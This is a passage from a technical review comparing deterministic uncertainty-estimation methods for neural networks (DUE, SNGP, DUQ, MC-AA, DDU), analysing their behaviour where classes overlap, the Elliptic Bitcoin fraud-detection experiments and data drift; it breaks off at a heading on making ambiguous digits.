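where s sets the overall scale of the function and σ² is now the noise relative to that scale. The second term measures fit. The first penalises complexity, and it improves as the determinant shrinks. A 2021 analysis by Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk showed that when s has its best value, the fit term always equals −n/2. Any further gain has to come from a smaller determinant, and the determinant shrinks when the network gives different examples nearly the same features. In an ordinary Gaussian process the inputs stay put. Here the network can move them, and if σ² can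 approach zero, the objective has no upper limit.

With two examples, σ² = 0.01 and the best s, giving both examples identical features instead of features far apart raises the objective by 2.65 nats if both targets are 1, and lowers it by 2.65 nats if the targets are 1 and −1. So the objective favors merging examples whose targets agree, while conflicting labels push features apart or push the noise estimate up. Unfamiliar inputs are not part of this calculation, but they are still affected because a network that squeezes a class together tends to discard the directions in which unfamiliar inputs differ from that class.

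Noise may make feature collapse worse. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) argues, speculatively, that a large learned noise variance keeps the model's covariance matrix well conditioned even after the features have collapsed, so training does less to keep them apart. If so, collapse would be most likely on datasets with a lot of label noise.

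### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

DUE's remedy is the bi-Lipschitz constraint, which it pursues through the design of the network instead of DUQ's gradient penalty. A residual block adds a correction g to its input:

h(x) = x + g(x).

Suppose g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, with α below 1. The correction is then too small to cancel the difference between two inputs, and the triangle inequality gives

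(1 − α)·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)·‖x − x′‖.

For a chain of L such blocks, the two factors become (1 − α)ᴸ and (1 + α)ᴸ.

Spectral normalisation keeps α down. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. During training, the software estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, multiplies the matrix by c divided by the norm. This takes far less computation than DUQ's penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues extend it to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features by their spread. They found that in ordinary trained networks these layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and that 95% of the channels had a factor above 1.

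Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is loose. With α = 0.5 and twelve blocks, the network may shrink some distances to 0.0002 of their original size and stretch others 130-fold. In practice the condition does not hold. DUE uses c = 3, the lowest limit that did not reduce accuracy, and Hofman and colleagues use 6 for SNGP in their benchmark. Once α exceeds 1, the lower factor 1 − α is negative and no longer limits how much distances can shrink. Image networks also downsample, which discards information. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say DUE's main limitation is that nothing guarantees its uncertainty is correct, and that the downsampling layers are not bi-Lipschitz.

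Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), who developed SNGP, doubt that a strict constraint would be desirable anyway. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, they note that too tight a limit pushes each block towards leaving its input unchanged, which makes the classifier weak. They treat c as a setting to tune. Both groups cite a 2021 analysis by Smith and colleagues to partly explain why the loose version works. Smith and colleagues found that, under mild assumptions, such networks roughly preserve distances between the coarse, low-frequency parts of images.

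Another approach is to accept the collapse and use features from other layers. Jimenez and Katzfuss, in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, fit Gaussian processes to the outputs of several hidden layers of a trained network, which needs no retraining. However, *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links feature collapse to neural collapse, the tendency of a class's features to converge on one point, and notes that this can also happen in intermediate layers, so using earlier layers may not avoid the problem.

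### DUE's original results

The main test was again CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Every method used a wide residual network. DUQ used its kernel distance as the score, and the others used predictive entropy. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Relative training time | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| SV-DKL with DUE's constraints | 2 | 95.7% | 0.959 |
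| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| Single softmax network | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 |

DUE came within 0.009 of the ensemble. Each figure has a standard error of 0.005, so the gap has a standard error of about 0.007 and could be due to chance. DUE took only slightly longer to train than the softmax network, at 107 seconds per pass through the training data against 103, but its accuracy was 0.6 points lower. Ten inducing points were enough, and accuracy with 1,000 was 95.5%.

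To show that the constraint matters, van Amersfoort and colleagues also trained the two older deep kernel models without it. SV-DKL scored 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it, though its accuracy without the constraint was still 93.6%. GPDNN scored 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. These differences are big, but the experiment changed the architecture as well as the constraint. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained ones used the wide residual network with spectral normalisation.

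Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison for SNGP in 2022, keeping the residual network and removing only the normalisation. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.964 without normalisation and 0.960 with it. For this pair of datasets, the residual network or some other difference from VGG-19 probably accounts for most of SV-DKL's recovery. Normalisation did help on text, raising the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 in a test where a chatbot had to recognise requests outside its 150 services. Preserved distances may not be the reason for this gain. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) notes that spectral normalisation also regularises a network, which could improve its uncertainty estimates by itself.

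DUE's regression test used about 750 records from a study of infant health. The task was to predict how much a treatment would help each individual and to refer the most uncertain cases to an expert. When DUE referred the 10% of cases with the highest variance, the typical error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred a random 10%. For an ensemble of five networks, the error was 0.76 when it referred the most uncertain cases and 1.14 when it referred random ones. In research on treatment effects, "overlap" is instead the requirement that similar people appear in both the treated and the untreated group. Where they don't, data are missing, and a Gaussian process's variance measures the resulting uncertainty.

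None of this tests an overlap between classes. On the two moons dataset, DUE was certain on the crescents and uncertain elsewhere, including the space between them. That space contains few examples, so high uncertainty there does not show that DUE can recognise a dense region of mixed labels.

### SNGP and the minimax rule

Liu and colleagues reach a similar design from a worst-case argument. A model can learn the class probabilities for inputs like its training data, but for other inputs the true probabilities could be anything. Suppose an adversary picks the true class for those other inputs, and we grade the model with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of its probabilities, so lower is better. With two classes, a 98% prediction for the wrong class scores 1.92. A 50% prediction scores 0.5 whichever class the adversary picks, and every other prediction has a higher worst-case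 score.

The best strategy overall, which they call the minimax solution, mixes the learned prediction with a uniform one:

p(y | x) = w·p_learned(y | x) + (1 − w)/K,

where K is the number of classes and w is the probability that the input is familiar. If the network gives 98% for a class and w is 0.3, the mixture gives 64%. The same rule is optimal for the log score and a broader family of losses. It can be too cautious, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in 2022. A pickup truck may belong to none of the training classes, but "truck" is still a better guess than "frog".

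The rule does not specify how to find w. Liu and colleagues infer that a model needs to measure distance from its training data, which they call distance awareness. This inference is less formal than the theorem, because other estimates of familiarity, such as a density, could also supply w. The rule's output also does not distinguish ambiguity from novelty. If the learned prediction is 50% for each of two classes, the mixture is 50% for each class at every value of w.

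SNGP does not compute w explicitly. It approximates the mixture with spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process layer, but instead of inducing points it uses random features. The layer takes the network's features h, multiplies them by a fixed matrix W of random normal numbers, adds random offsets b and applies a cosine:

Φ = √(2/D)·cos(−Wh + b).

The dot product of two such vectors approximates the RBF kernel between the original features, and the approximation improves as D grows. Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024. Each class score is then a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in Φ. This turns an infinite-dimensional problem into a linear model in which only the weights, β, need learning.

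The variance comes from a Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution over the weights with a normal distribution centred on the best fit. Its width depends on how sharply the objective curves there. For two classes, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Φᵢ Φᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the fitted probability for training example i. One pass through the data at the end of training is enough to compute it. The variance of the class score at a new input is ΦᵀΣΦ, with Φ taken at that input.

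This treats the network's features as known and only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that SNGP therefore misses the uncertainty between the different solutions that separately trained networks would find. DUE has the same limitation.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks at telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images. SNGP had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.990, against 0.964 for the ensemble, and took 6 milliseconds per image against 38. On the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, SNGP reached 0.905 and the ensemble 0.888. They used a score that, in their tests, worked better for distance-aware models than the usual scores did. In 2022, with the highest class probability as the score, SNGP still beat an ensemble of ten on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.947, but lost on CIFAR-100,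 with 0.902 against 0.914. An ensemble of SNGP models did best on both.

### Inducing points or random features

Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that random features give the wrong uncertainty when there is a lot of data. If a model has 1,024 weights, enough examples from anywhere will determine all of them, and the model will then be certain everywhere, even where it has no training examples. An exact Gaussian process is not limited to a finite number of weights.

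They show this with a one-dimensional regression problem that has a gap in the data between −3 and 3. SNGP's error band was wide in the gap with 1,000 examples, but with a million it was as narrow there as in the regions with data. DUE's band was about the same at both dataset sizes.

Liu and colleagues reran this type of problem in 2022 and found a fault in the inducing-point model instead. Away from the data, its predictions depended on where the inducing points lay and did not return to zero. Their random features followed the exact Gaussian process closely, apart from some ripples. They do not claim that random features are better, and they say newer inducing-point methods may fix the fault.

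The objection is weaker for classification at a given dataset size, because confident examples add little to Σ⁻¹. A million examples at p = 0.99 contribute about as much as 40,000 at p = 0.5. The weakness also doesn't show on CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues report 0.960 for SNGP, about the same as DUE's 0.958. SNGP's 0.940 in DUE's comparison came from a different implementation and a different score, so DUE's lead there is not strong evidence for inducing points.

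### Three readings of one model in the overlap

In Gaussian process regression, the variance doesn't depend directly on the labels. Suppose we code two classes as 0 and 1 and fit a Gaussian process with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1 to 100 examples at a single input. The variance at that input is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01, whether all 100 labels are 1 or 50 of them are 0. Labels affect the variance indirectly, because training uses them to set the features, the length scale and one noise level for the whole dataset, but they cannot raise it just in a region where the classes overlap. This isn't a defect in itself, because the variance measures how well the data determine the average label, and 100 examples determine it quite well even when the labels are evenly split.

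Classification changes this, in a direction that may be surprising. In the Laplace formula, each example adds p(1 − p) to the precision, which is the inverse of the variance. That quantity is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A label that was almost certain beforehand does little to distinguish a large class score from a very large one. If n examples share one input and nothing else affects it, then

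variance = 1 / (1 + n·p(1 − p)).

A hundred examples at p = 0.5 give a variance of 1/26, or 0.04, while a hundred at p = 0.99 give 1/1.99, or 0.50. The variance can therefore be lowest where the classes are most mixed. This calculation takes p = 0.99 as given. If the only evidence were 100 unanimous labels at this one input, the prior would keep the fitted probability at 0.966 and the variance would be 0.24, still six times as high as at p = 0.5. DUE fits its Gaussian process with the ELBO instead of the Laplace approximation, but in the two-class version of this example, the variance of the best normal fit follows nearly the same formula, with p(1 − p) averaged over the remaining uncertainty.

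Now treat the class score as normally distributed with this variance, pass it through the logistic function, and compute the mutual information and the predictive entropy in nats:

| Input | Variance of the class score | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: 100 examples at p = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.693 |
| Clean region: 100 examples at p = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.068 |
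| Far from all data | 1.00 | 0.094 | 0.693 |

In the overlap the mutual information is close to zero while the predictive entropy is at its maximum. The samples all agree that the probability is about 0.5. Far from the data, the entropy is at its maximum again, this time because the samples disagree and average out to 0.5. (In DUE, each class score returns to a learned constant and not to exactly 0, so the entropy there is only near its maximum if those constants are similar.)

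The mutual information is slightly higher in the overlap than in the clean region, although the variance is lower there. For small variances, the mutual information is roughly half the variance times p(1 − p). As n grows, this approaches 1/(2n) whatever the mix of classes, so the mutual information depends almost entirely on the number of training examples nearby. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, the data are about twice as dense at the tie, x = 0, as at x = 2. With 242 examples at the tie and 123 at x = 2, the mutual information is 0.002 at the tie and 0.003 at x = 2, so it ranks the most ambiguous input as the safer of the two.

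A score that ignores ambiguity is useful for choosing which examples to label. In the doctoral thesis, van Amersfoort uses DUE's regression variance to decide which patients' outcomes to obtain, combined with a check that treated and untreated patients are comparable. This method estimated treatment effects accurately with fewer labels than random selection. The same score is less useful for catching a classifier's mistakes, because it misses ambiguous inputs, where mistakes are most common.

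Predictive entropy is high where classes overlap, and van Amersfoort and colleagues use it to score DUE in all their classification experiments. The 2021 study of Bitcoin and Ethereum data used mutual information instead. Mutual information should be low in an overlap region, so a low score there does not by itself show that DUE's class probabilities miss the ambiguity.

However, DUE's variance depends on an input's distance to a small number of inducing points, and not directly on its distance to the training data. If two inducing points are four length scales apart, an input halfway between them has a variance of at least 0.96, however many training examples lie there. If they are one length scale apart, the minimum is 0.03. DUE starts training with a length scale equal to the average distance between features, which is close to the second case, but training can change both the length scale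 and the features. A DUE model with ten inducing points might therefore show high variance in an overlap only because none of the ten is near it.

SNGP can avoid sampling by using an approximate formula for the class probabilities, which for two classes is

p = sigmoid( score / √(1 + (π/8)·variance) ).

The score reflects the distance to the decision boundary, and the variance reflects the distance to the training data. At a tie the score is 0, so p is 0.5 for any variance. Variance alone changes a confident prediction only slightly. For example, a score of 4 gives 98.2% with no variance and 96.7% with a variance of 1. SNGP's entropy is high far from the data mostly because the score falls back to 0 there.

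A 2022 extension of SNGP by Fortuin and colleagues adds a random deviation to each class score to represent noise that varies from input to input. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) builds on this extension.

Liu and colleagues call distance to the training data and distance to the decision boundary "equally important" as measures of uncertainty, and base the choice between them on the task. They recommend distance to the boundary when new inputs come from the same source as the training data and the aim is to find ambiguous ones, and distance to the training data when inputs may shift and a confident error would be dangerous.

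## The Bitcoin and Ethereum experiments that reported the weakness

In *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021) proposed MC-AA (Monte Carlo adversarial attack) and compared it with DUQ, DUE and MC dropout on Bitcoin transactions and Ethereum accounts. They found DUQ unreliable on noisy points and wrote that DUE misses points between overlapping classes. The finding about DUE depends on whether they used its entropy or its mutual information, because the two can rank the same ambiguous input at opposite ends of the scale.

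### From dropout to DUQ and DUE

The criticism was first made of MC dropout. Earlier the same year, Alarab, Prakoonwit and Nacer (2021), in *Illustrative Discussion of MC-Dropout in General Dataset*, trained a small network, with hidden layers of 100 and 81 units, on 1,000 artificial points in a plane. They then ran three hand-picked points through it 100 times with dropout switched on. The mutual information was 0 for a point far from all the training data, 1 (the maximum) for a point near the decision boundary, and only 0.229 for a point where the two classes overlapped.

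Alarab and colleagues explain the low value by saying that dropout works by shifting the boundary between the classes, and the boundary hardly moves where the classes overlap, so the 100 predictions nearly agree. This seems right, but it is also how mutual information is meant to behave. The lowest of the three thresholds they used on this dataset, 0.2, would still have flagged the point. In their conclusion, they even praise dropout for dealing well with misclassified points between classes.

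The zero for the faraway point is a more serious failure, because mutual information should be high there. The same thing happened on Bitcoin data. When given 100 random inputs unlike any real transaction, the network classified all of them as lawful with zero uncertainty.

Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022) restate the case more broadly in *Uncertainty estimation based adversarial attack in multi-class classification*. Dropout and deep ensembles both vary the decision boundary, which has little effect on the prediction for a point in an overlap region. DUQ detects inputs far from the training data, and points in an overlap region are not far from it. The same reasoning applies to DUE's variance. It fits DUQ less well, because when the training data contain the overlap, DUQ's loss pulls the similarity score of an input tied between two classes towards 0.5.

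### Moving the input instead of the boundary

MC-AA keeps the network fixed and moves the input. It borrows the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier:

x_ε = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

J is the network's loss for input x and label y. The sign function keeps only the direction of each feature's gradient, so every feature moves by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

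MC-AA shifts the input using a series of ε values in equal steps from −ε_max to ε_max, whereas an attacker uses one positive ε. The shifted copies lie on a straight line through the input. The network classifies each copy, and the uncertainty score is the mutual information of these predictions. With two classes, y can be either label, because swapping the label only reverses the direction of the shifts, and the symmetric range produces the same copies.

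A simple classifier shows what this measures. Suppose the probability of class 2 is the logistic function of a linear score, z = w·x + b. Moving every feature by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign changes z by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the copies sweep out the range

z − ε_max·Σ|wᵢ| to z + ε_max·Σ|wᵢ|.

The predicted class changes along the way only if |z| is less than ε_max·Σ|wᵢ|, which means that the input lies within ε_max of the boundary, with distance measured as the largest change to any single feature. MC-AA therefore marks out a band that extends ε_max on either side of the decision boundary.

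In the earlier example of two classes on a line, centred at −1 and 1, the score is z = 2x. If the input moves by up to 1 in each direction, in many small steps, the values in nats are:

| x | Entropy of the class probabilities | MC-AA's mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.00008 | 0.000005 |

The two columns rank the inputs in the same order. For a linear score and small steps, this holds at any band width because both quantities fall steadily as |z| grows. MC-AA would then have exactly the same AUROC as the entropy of the ordinary class probabilities, which takes one forward pass and no gradient. Like that entropy, it would also fail to flag the unfamiliar input at x = 6.

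In real networks, which are nonlinear, MC-AA can differ from entropy where the predicted probability changes faster in some places than in others. Suppose the network is steep near one stretch of the boundary, with z = 40x, and the input is at x = 0.1. The network assigns class 2 a probability of 98.2%, so the entropy is only 0.09. If MC-AA moves the input by up to 0.5 each way, about 40% of the copies land on the other side of the boundary, where the network confidently predicts class 1, and the mutual information is about 0.59. This difference could be an advantage with an overconfident network, which has a sharp boundary through data that are actually mixed.

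MC-AA can miss an overlap between classes where the prediction is flat. Suppose the labels across a wide region are fair coin flips and the network correctly predicts 50% throughout. Moving the input doesn't change the prediction, so MC-AA's mutual information is 0 even though the entropy is at its maximum. MC-AA responds to steep changes in the prediction, which often but not always accompany class overlap. It uses the same formula as dropout, but it measures disagreement between predictions for neighbouring inputs, which indicates little about the model's epistemic uncertainty.

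### The data and the four outcomes

The Bitcoin data come from Elliptic, a company that analyses blockchains (the public ledgers of cryptocurrencies). Weber, Domeniconi and colleagues released the data with *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019). The dataset contains more than 200,000 transactions, each with 166 features, some of which are based on non-public information. The task is to tell illicit transactions, such as ransom payments or money laundering, from lawful ones. Only 46,564 transactions are labelled, and 9.8% of these are illicit.

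The transactions fall into 49 time steps of about two weeks. Alarab and Prakoonwit split them by time, which is closer to real use than a random split because a detector in use has to classify transactions made after its training. In the January paper on dropout, they trained the network on the first 34 steps and tested it on the last 15. It had the same two layers of 100 and 81 units as the network for the artificial points. Its inputs were the 93 features that describe a transaction itself, excluding its time step and the features that summarise its neighbours.

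The second dataset consists of Ethereum accounts, which Alarab and Prakoonwit divided at random.

To score each method, they crossed two questions: whether the prediction was right, and whether the uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | True negative | False positive |
| Wrong prediction | False negative | True positive |

A "positive" here is an error that the method should flag, whether or not the transaction was illicit. Varying the threshold gives the AUROC for misclassification detection.

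The experiments also compare the methods at fixed thresholds, using measures such as the share of wrong predictions that each method flags. These comparisons are harder to trust. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022) describe rescaling each method's scores so that the lowest in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. One very high score can then push a method's other scores toward 0, so a threshold of 0.5 may flag a tenth of the inputs for one method and almost none for another. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

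### The result and its cost

On the Bitcoin data, MC-AA reached an AUROC of 0.80, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the Ethereum accounts, MC-AA reached 0.88.

The Bitcoin gap is probably not due to which transactions happened to be in the test set. The January network had an accuracy of 0.966 on 16,670 labelled test transactions, or about 570 errors, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.01. This doesn't account for differences between training runs or possible differences in the kinds of errors each method made. DUQ and DUE are separate models from the ordinary network, so they get different transactions wrong, and a model that makes fewer mistakes may be left with ones that are harder to detect.

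The drawback of MC-AA is that it also flags more correct predictions. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022) argue that this matters little because a person can check the flagged cases, but checking is expensive in fraud detection. With about 16,100 correct predictions and 570 errors, flagging 10% of the correct ones would give investigators about 1,610 needless cases, nearly three times the total number of errors.

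They chose the width of MC-AA's band by its AUROC on validation data. This is a legitimate way to tune a method, and van Amersfoort and colleagues similarly used misclassification detection to set DUQ's gradient penalty for photographs. But it means that MC-AA had a setting tuned to the same metric used to compare the methods. A fair test would tune the other methods in the same way, including the choice of which score to take from the model.

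### The missing entropy baseline

That choice of score matters most for the claim about DUE. Alarab and Prakoonwit scored both DUE and dropout by mutual information, which stays low where classes overlap and training data is plentiful, however ambiguous the input is. Van Amersfoort and colleagues scored DUE's classifications by predictive entropy, which is high there. DUE's low AUROC may therefore come from using a score that isn't designed to detect this kind of error, and its predicted probabilities may still have shown that the inputs were ambiguous. The same objection applies to dropout.

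It does not apply to DUQ, which has no sampled predictions to compare. The 2021 study does not state which number it used as DUQ's uncertainty, while the 2022 paper gives it as the highest kernel value. In principle this value should be lower for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones, so a poor result for DUQ is harder to attribute to the score. The result could reflect a real weakness or the difficulty of training DUQ well.

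The study also lacks the most obvious baseline, the entropy of the ordinary network's softmax output. With two classes, entropy ranks inputs in the same order as the highest class probability, which is Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline. The comparison is especially relevant here because MC-AA and entropy give the same ranking when the score is linear. If entropy had also reached 0.80 on the Bitcoin data, the experiment would show only that mutual information is a poor way to find misclassifications, whereas an entropy result of 0.75 would have justified MC-AA's extra passes.

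### Errors that may come from drift

Alarab and Prakoonwit interpret the undetected errors as points where the classes overlap, but the AUROC counts every wrong prediction, whatever its cause. The errors on the Bitcoin data have at least one other likely cause, a change in illicit activity during the test period.

*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) breaks the results down by time step. Illicit transactions make up 11.6% of the labelled training data but only 6.5% of the test data, and 0.3% at step 46. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) reports a similar decline, from 14.3% in early periods to 5.3% in later ones. Every model Maganti tested became nearly useless after step 42, around the time a large illegal market shut down. One graph neural network, which also uses the links between transactions, caught an average of 54% of illicit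 transactions in steps 35 to 42 but only 9% in steps 43 to 49.

Maganti attributes the collapse mainly to the falling share of illicit transactions and argues that their features stayed about the same. The numbers don't fit this explanation very well. The percentage caught counts only illicit transactions, so having fewer of them should not lower it if their features and the model haven't changed. By step 49, illicit transactions were back to 11.8% of the total, slightly above the training level, yet the network caught just 4% of them.

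It seems more likely that the illicit transactions had come to resemble lawful ones in the features the models relied on. Maganti argues that the features were stable because a measure of how far each test step differs from the training data stayed nearly constant. But the great majority of the transactions measured are lawful, so a change in the small illicit group could easily have little effect on the result.

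By a rough calculation, illicit transactions missed in steps 43 to 49 could make up some 40% of the January network's errors. The network's accuracy and its F1 score of 0.729 (F1 combines the share of illicit transactions caught with the share of alarms that were correct) together imply about 320 missed illicit transactions and 250 false alarms, or 570 errors in total. Maganti counts about 250 illicit transactions in those steps. If the January network also caught only 9% of them, it missed about 230.

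These errors would be far from the decision boundary. If the network confidently classifies a new kind of illicit transaction as lawful, neither entropy nor MC-AA would flag it. A distance score such as DUE's variance might be more likely to flag it if its features differ from anything in training. But if they match those of ordinary lawful transactions, the case is the same as an example with a contrary label, and no score computed from the input can detect it.

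Alarab and colleagues noticed that most of the dropout network's errors on the Bitcoin data looked certain. Rejecting the uncertain predictions at a threshold of 0.5 raised accuracy only from 0.966 to 0.967. They suggested that the confident errors might lie far from the training data, like their artificial point, or that the features might be too weak, so that these transactions sat among the wrong class and no machine learning model could detect them. Neither explanation involves a failure specific to overlap regions, and the second would attribute the errors to the features rather than to the method, whether DUQ, DUE or dropout.

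Another classifier would have avoided some of the errors. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the best model in the original tests by Weber and colleagues. In Maganti's tests, it had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary neural network given the same 165 features. Transactions that the forest classifies reliably but the network gets wrong can't be inherently ambiguous given those features, so at least part of the apparent noise comes from the network's limitations.

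The labels may also contain mistakes. Elliptic assigned them partly by rules of thumb. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026), which re-evaluates an extended version of the data, cites a paper subtitled "What's Inside the Elliptic Bitcoin Dataset (and Why It Is Wrong)".

Drift is less likely to affect the Ethereum result because a random split gives the training and test accounts the same mix. MC-AA's AUROC is higher on Ethereum (0.88) than on Bitcoin (0.80), which is consistent with drift making some of the Bitcoin errors undetectable, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that drift is the cause.

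### An artificial overlap with few points in it

Alarab and Prakoonwit also used artificial data, for which the correct answer can be calculated exactly. The two classes are circular normal distributions in a plane, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both dimensions.

These classes barely overlap. Their centres are √2 (about 1.414) apart, so the best boundary is 0.707, or 2.83 standard deviations, from each centre. About 0.23% of each class's normally distributed points fall across it, so the best possible classifier would get only about 28 of 12,000 points wrong. It would be less than 90% confident on only about 80.

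The training data are also about 27 times less dense at the midpoint between the clouds than at their centres, so a score based on distance or density could reasonably flag points there because the data are sparse. The hard case for such scores is a dense overlap, like the one around x = 0 in the earlier example on a line, and this dataset doesn't contain one.

It does give a clear picture of what MC-AA's band costs. For a classifier that has learned the true probabilities, the numbers of points inside the band are:

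| Half-width of the band (ε_max) | Errors flagged, of about 28 | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 114 |
| 0.2 | Nearly all | About 510 |

Doubling the width catches the last four errors but adds roughly 400 false alarms. Ranking the points by entropy would give exactly the same tradeoff, because the true boundary here is a straight line.

### Later tests by the same researchers

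The follow-ups come from the same researchers. In 2022, they extended MC-AA to more than two classes and added deep ensembles to the comparison, but left out DUE. On MNIST digits, MC-AA reached an AUROC of 0.98, the highest of the four methods. The rescaled uncertainty scores were:

| Method | Mean for correct predictions | Mean for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MC-AA | 0.099 | 0.765 |
| MC dropout | 0.016 | 0.456 |
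| Deep ensemble | 0.012 | 0.398 |
| DUQ | 0.073 | 0.272 |

The raw gaps partly reflect the rescaling. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of that method's scores gives a fairer comparison. MC-AA still leads with 4.1, followed by dropout at 2.7, the ensemble at 2.4 and DUQ at 1.4. This is the best evidence that DUQ in particular is weak at catching a classifier's mistakes, because its score was not mutual information. However, DUQ's centroids used a momentum of 0.9, below the original work's range of 0.99 to 0.999, so each batch moved them much more. The dropout and ensemble scores were again mutual information, and softmax entropy was again missing.

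On Cora, a network of 2,708 academic papers in seven subjects, DUQ flagged the largest share of wrong predictions with all six network designs. But its overall accuracy at separating right from wrong predictions was poor, which suggests that it also flagged too many correct ones. MC-AA did badly with one of the designs. Alarab and Prakoonwit explain that with several classes, a step along the sign of the gradient may never leave the predicted class, so the prediction hardly changes. When they turned the task into one class against the rest, choosing the class with the most errors, MC-AA reached 0.889. They acknowledge that they don't know in advance when the multi-class version will work.

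Alarab and Prakoonwit (2023), in *Uncertainty estimation-based adversarial attacks*, returned to the Elliptic data with graph neural networks, added data from the software-sharing site GitHub, and again reported that MC-AA did best. According to the paper, more training data cannot reduce errors in overlapping classes. Alarab's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Novel Machine Learning Models Based Uncertainty Estimation and Sequential Predictions*, uses uncertainty to choose which blockchain data people should label. DUE's mutual information would be a better choice for that job than a score that concentrates on overlap regions, because new labels there would not reduce the errors.

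### A comparison that would settle the claim

The experiments support the claim that, on these two datasets, MC-AA ranked a network's errors better than mutual information from DUE and dropout did, and better than whatever score was used for DUQ. This is narrower than the general claim about DUQ and DUE. To test whether DUE misses ambiguous inputs, one could train a single DUE model and compare its predictive entropy, mutual information and MC-AA scores on the same test points, so that all three are judged on the same errors. MC-AA can run on the DUE model because it needs only class probabilities and a gradient. DUQ could be tested in the same way, by comparing its kernel distance with MC-AA applied to DUQ's outputs.

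For the Bitcoin data, AUROC should be reported separately for steps 35 to 42 and 43 to 49. If DUE's entropy matches MC-AA in the earlier steps and both fail in the later ones, the reported weakness comes from the choice of score and from drift. If MC-AA still leads in the earlier steps, then the sensitivity of a prediction to small changes in the input provides information about errors that is missing from DUE's probabilities. Even then, those errors could be on ambiguous inputs or on inputs that are merely close to a badly placed boundary. Telling the two apart requires data where the true ambiguity of each input is known.

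## Dirty-MNIST: separate scores for novelty and ambiguity

Dirty-MNIST comes close to providing data of known ambiguity. Half of its images are ordinary handwritten digits, and Mukhoti and colleagues made the other half ambiguous on purpose. They used it to test Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which gives each input separate scores for novelty and ambiguity from a single forward pass. In their main test, a method does badly if it flags the ambiguous digits, whereas in the fraud study DUQ and DUE were criticized for not flagging ambiguous points.

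### Two scores from one network

DDU uses an ordinary softmax classifier and doesn't change the training loss. Like DUE and SNGP, it relies on residual connections and spectral normalisation to preserve distances between inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues also changed the downsampling steps, which usually keep one position in every block of four. Theirs average all four, so the features remain sensitive to more of the image.

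After training, DDU runs the training set through the network once more and computes the mean μ_c and covariance matrix S_c of each class's features. These define a density over feature space, with one normal distribution per class:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, S_c),

where z is an input's feature vector and π_c is the share of training examples in class c. Statisticians call this fit Gaussian discriminant analysis. A low q(z) means that the training set contained little that resembled the input. The ambiguity score is the entropy of the softmax output. Valdenegro-Toro considers DDU much easier to implement than DUQ.

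DDU checks the density first. If it is low, DDU treats the input as unfamiliar and ignores the entropy, because the network had no examples there from which to learn class probabilities. If the density is high, the entropy can be trusted to show whether the input is ambiguous.

In the example of two classes centred at −1 and 1, suppose the network's only feature is x itself and the cutoff is the density that 1% of the data fall below. This cutoff is about 0.013, the density at x = ±3.33.

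| x | Density | Entropy (nats) | DDU's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.693 | Familiar, ambiguous |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.090 | Familiar, clear |
| 6 | 0.0000007 | Ignored | Unfamiliar |

Entropy alone ranked 6 safest of the three inputs, and density alone ranked 0 safest. Using the two scores in this order gives the right answer for all three inputs.

The result depends on how many training examples lie in the overlap. If the classes are centred at −3 and 3, the 1% cutoff is about 0.008 and the density at the tied midpoint is only 0.004, so DDU would classify the midpoint as unfamiliar and ignore its entropy. This is defensible because the training set has few examples there, but DDU can therefore detect ambiguity only in overlaps that contain a reasonable number of training examples.

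### Making ambiguous digits

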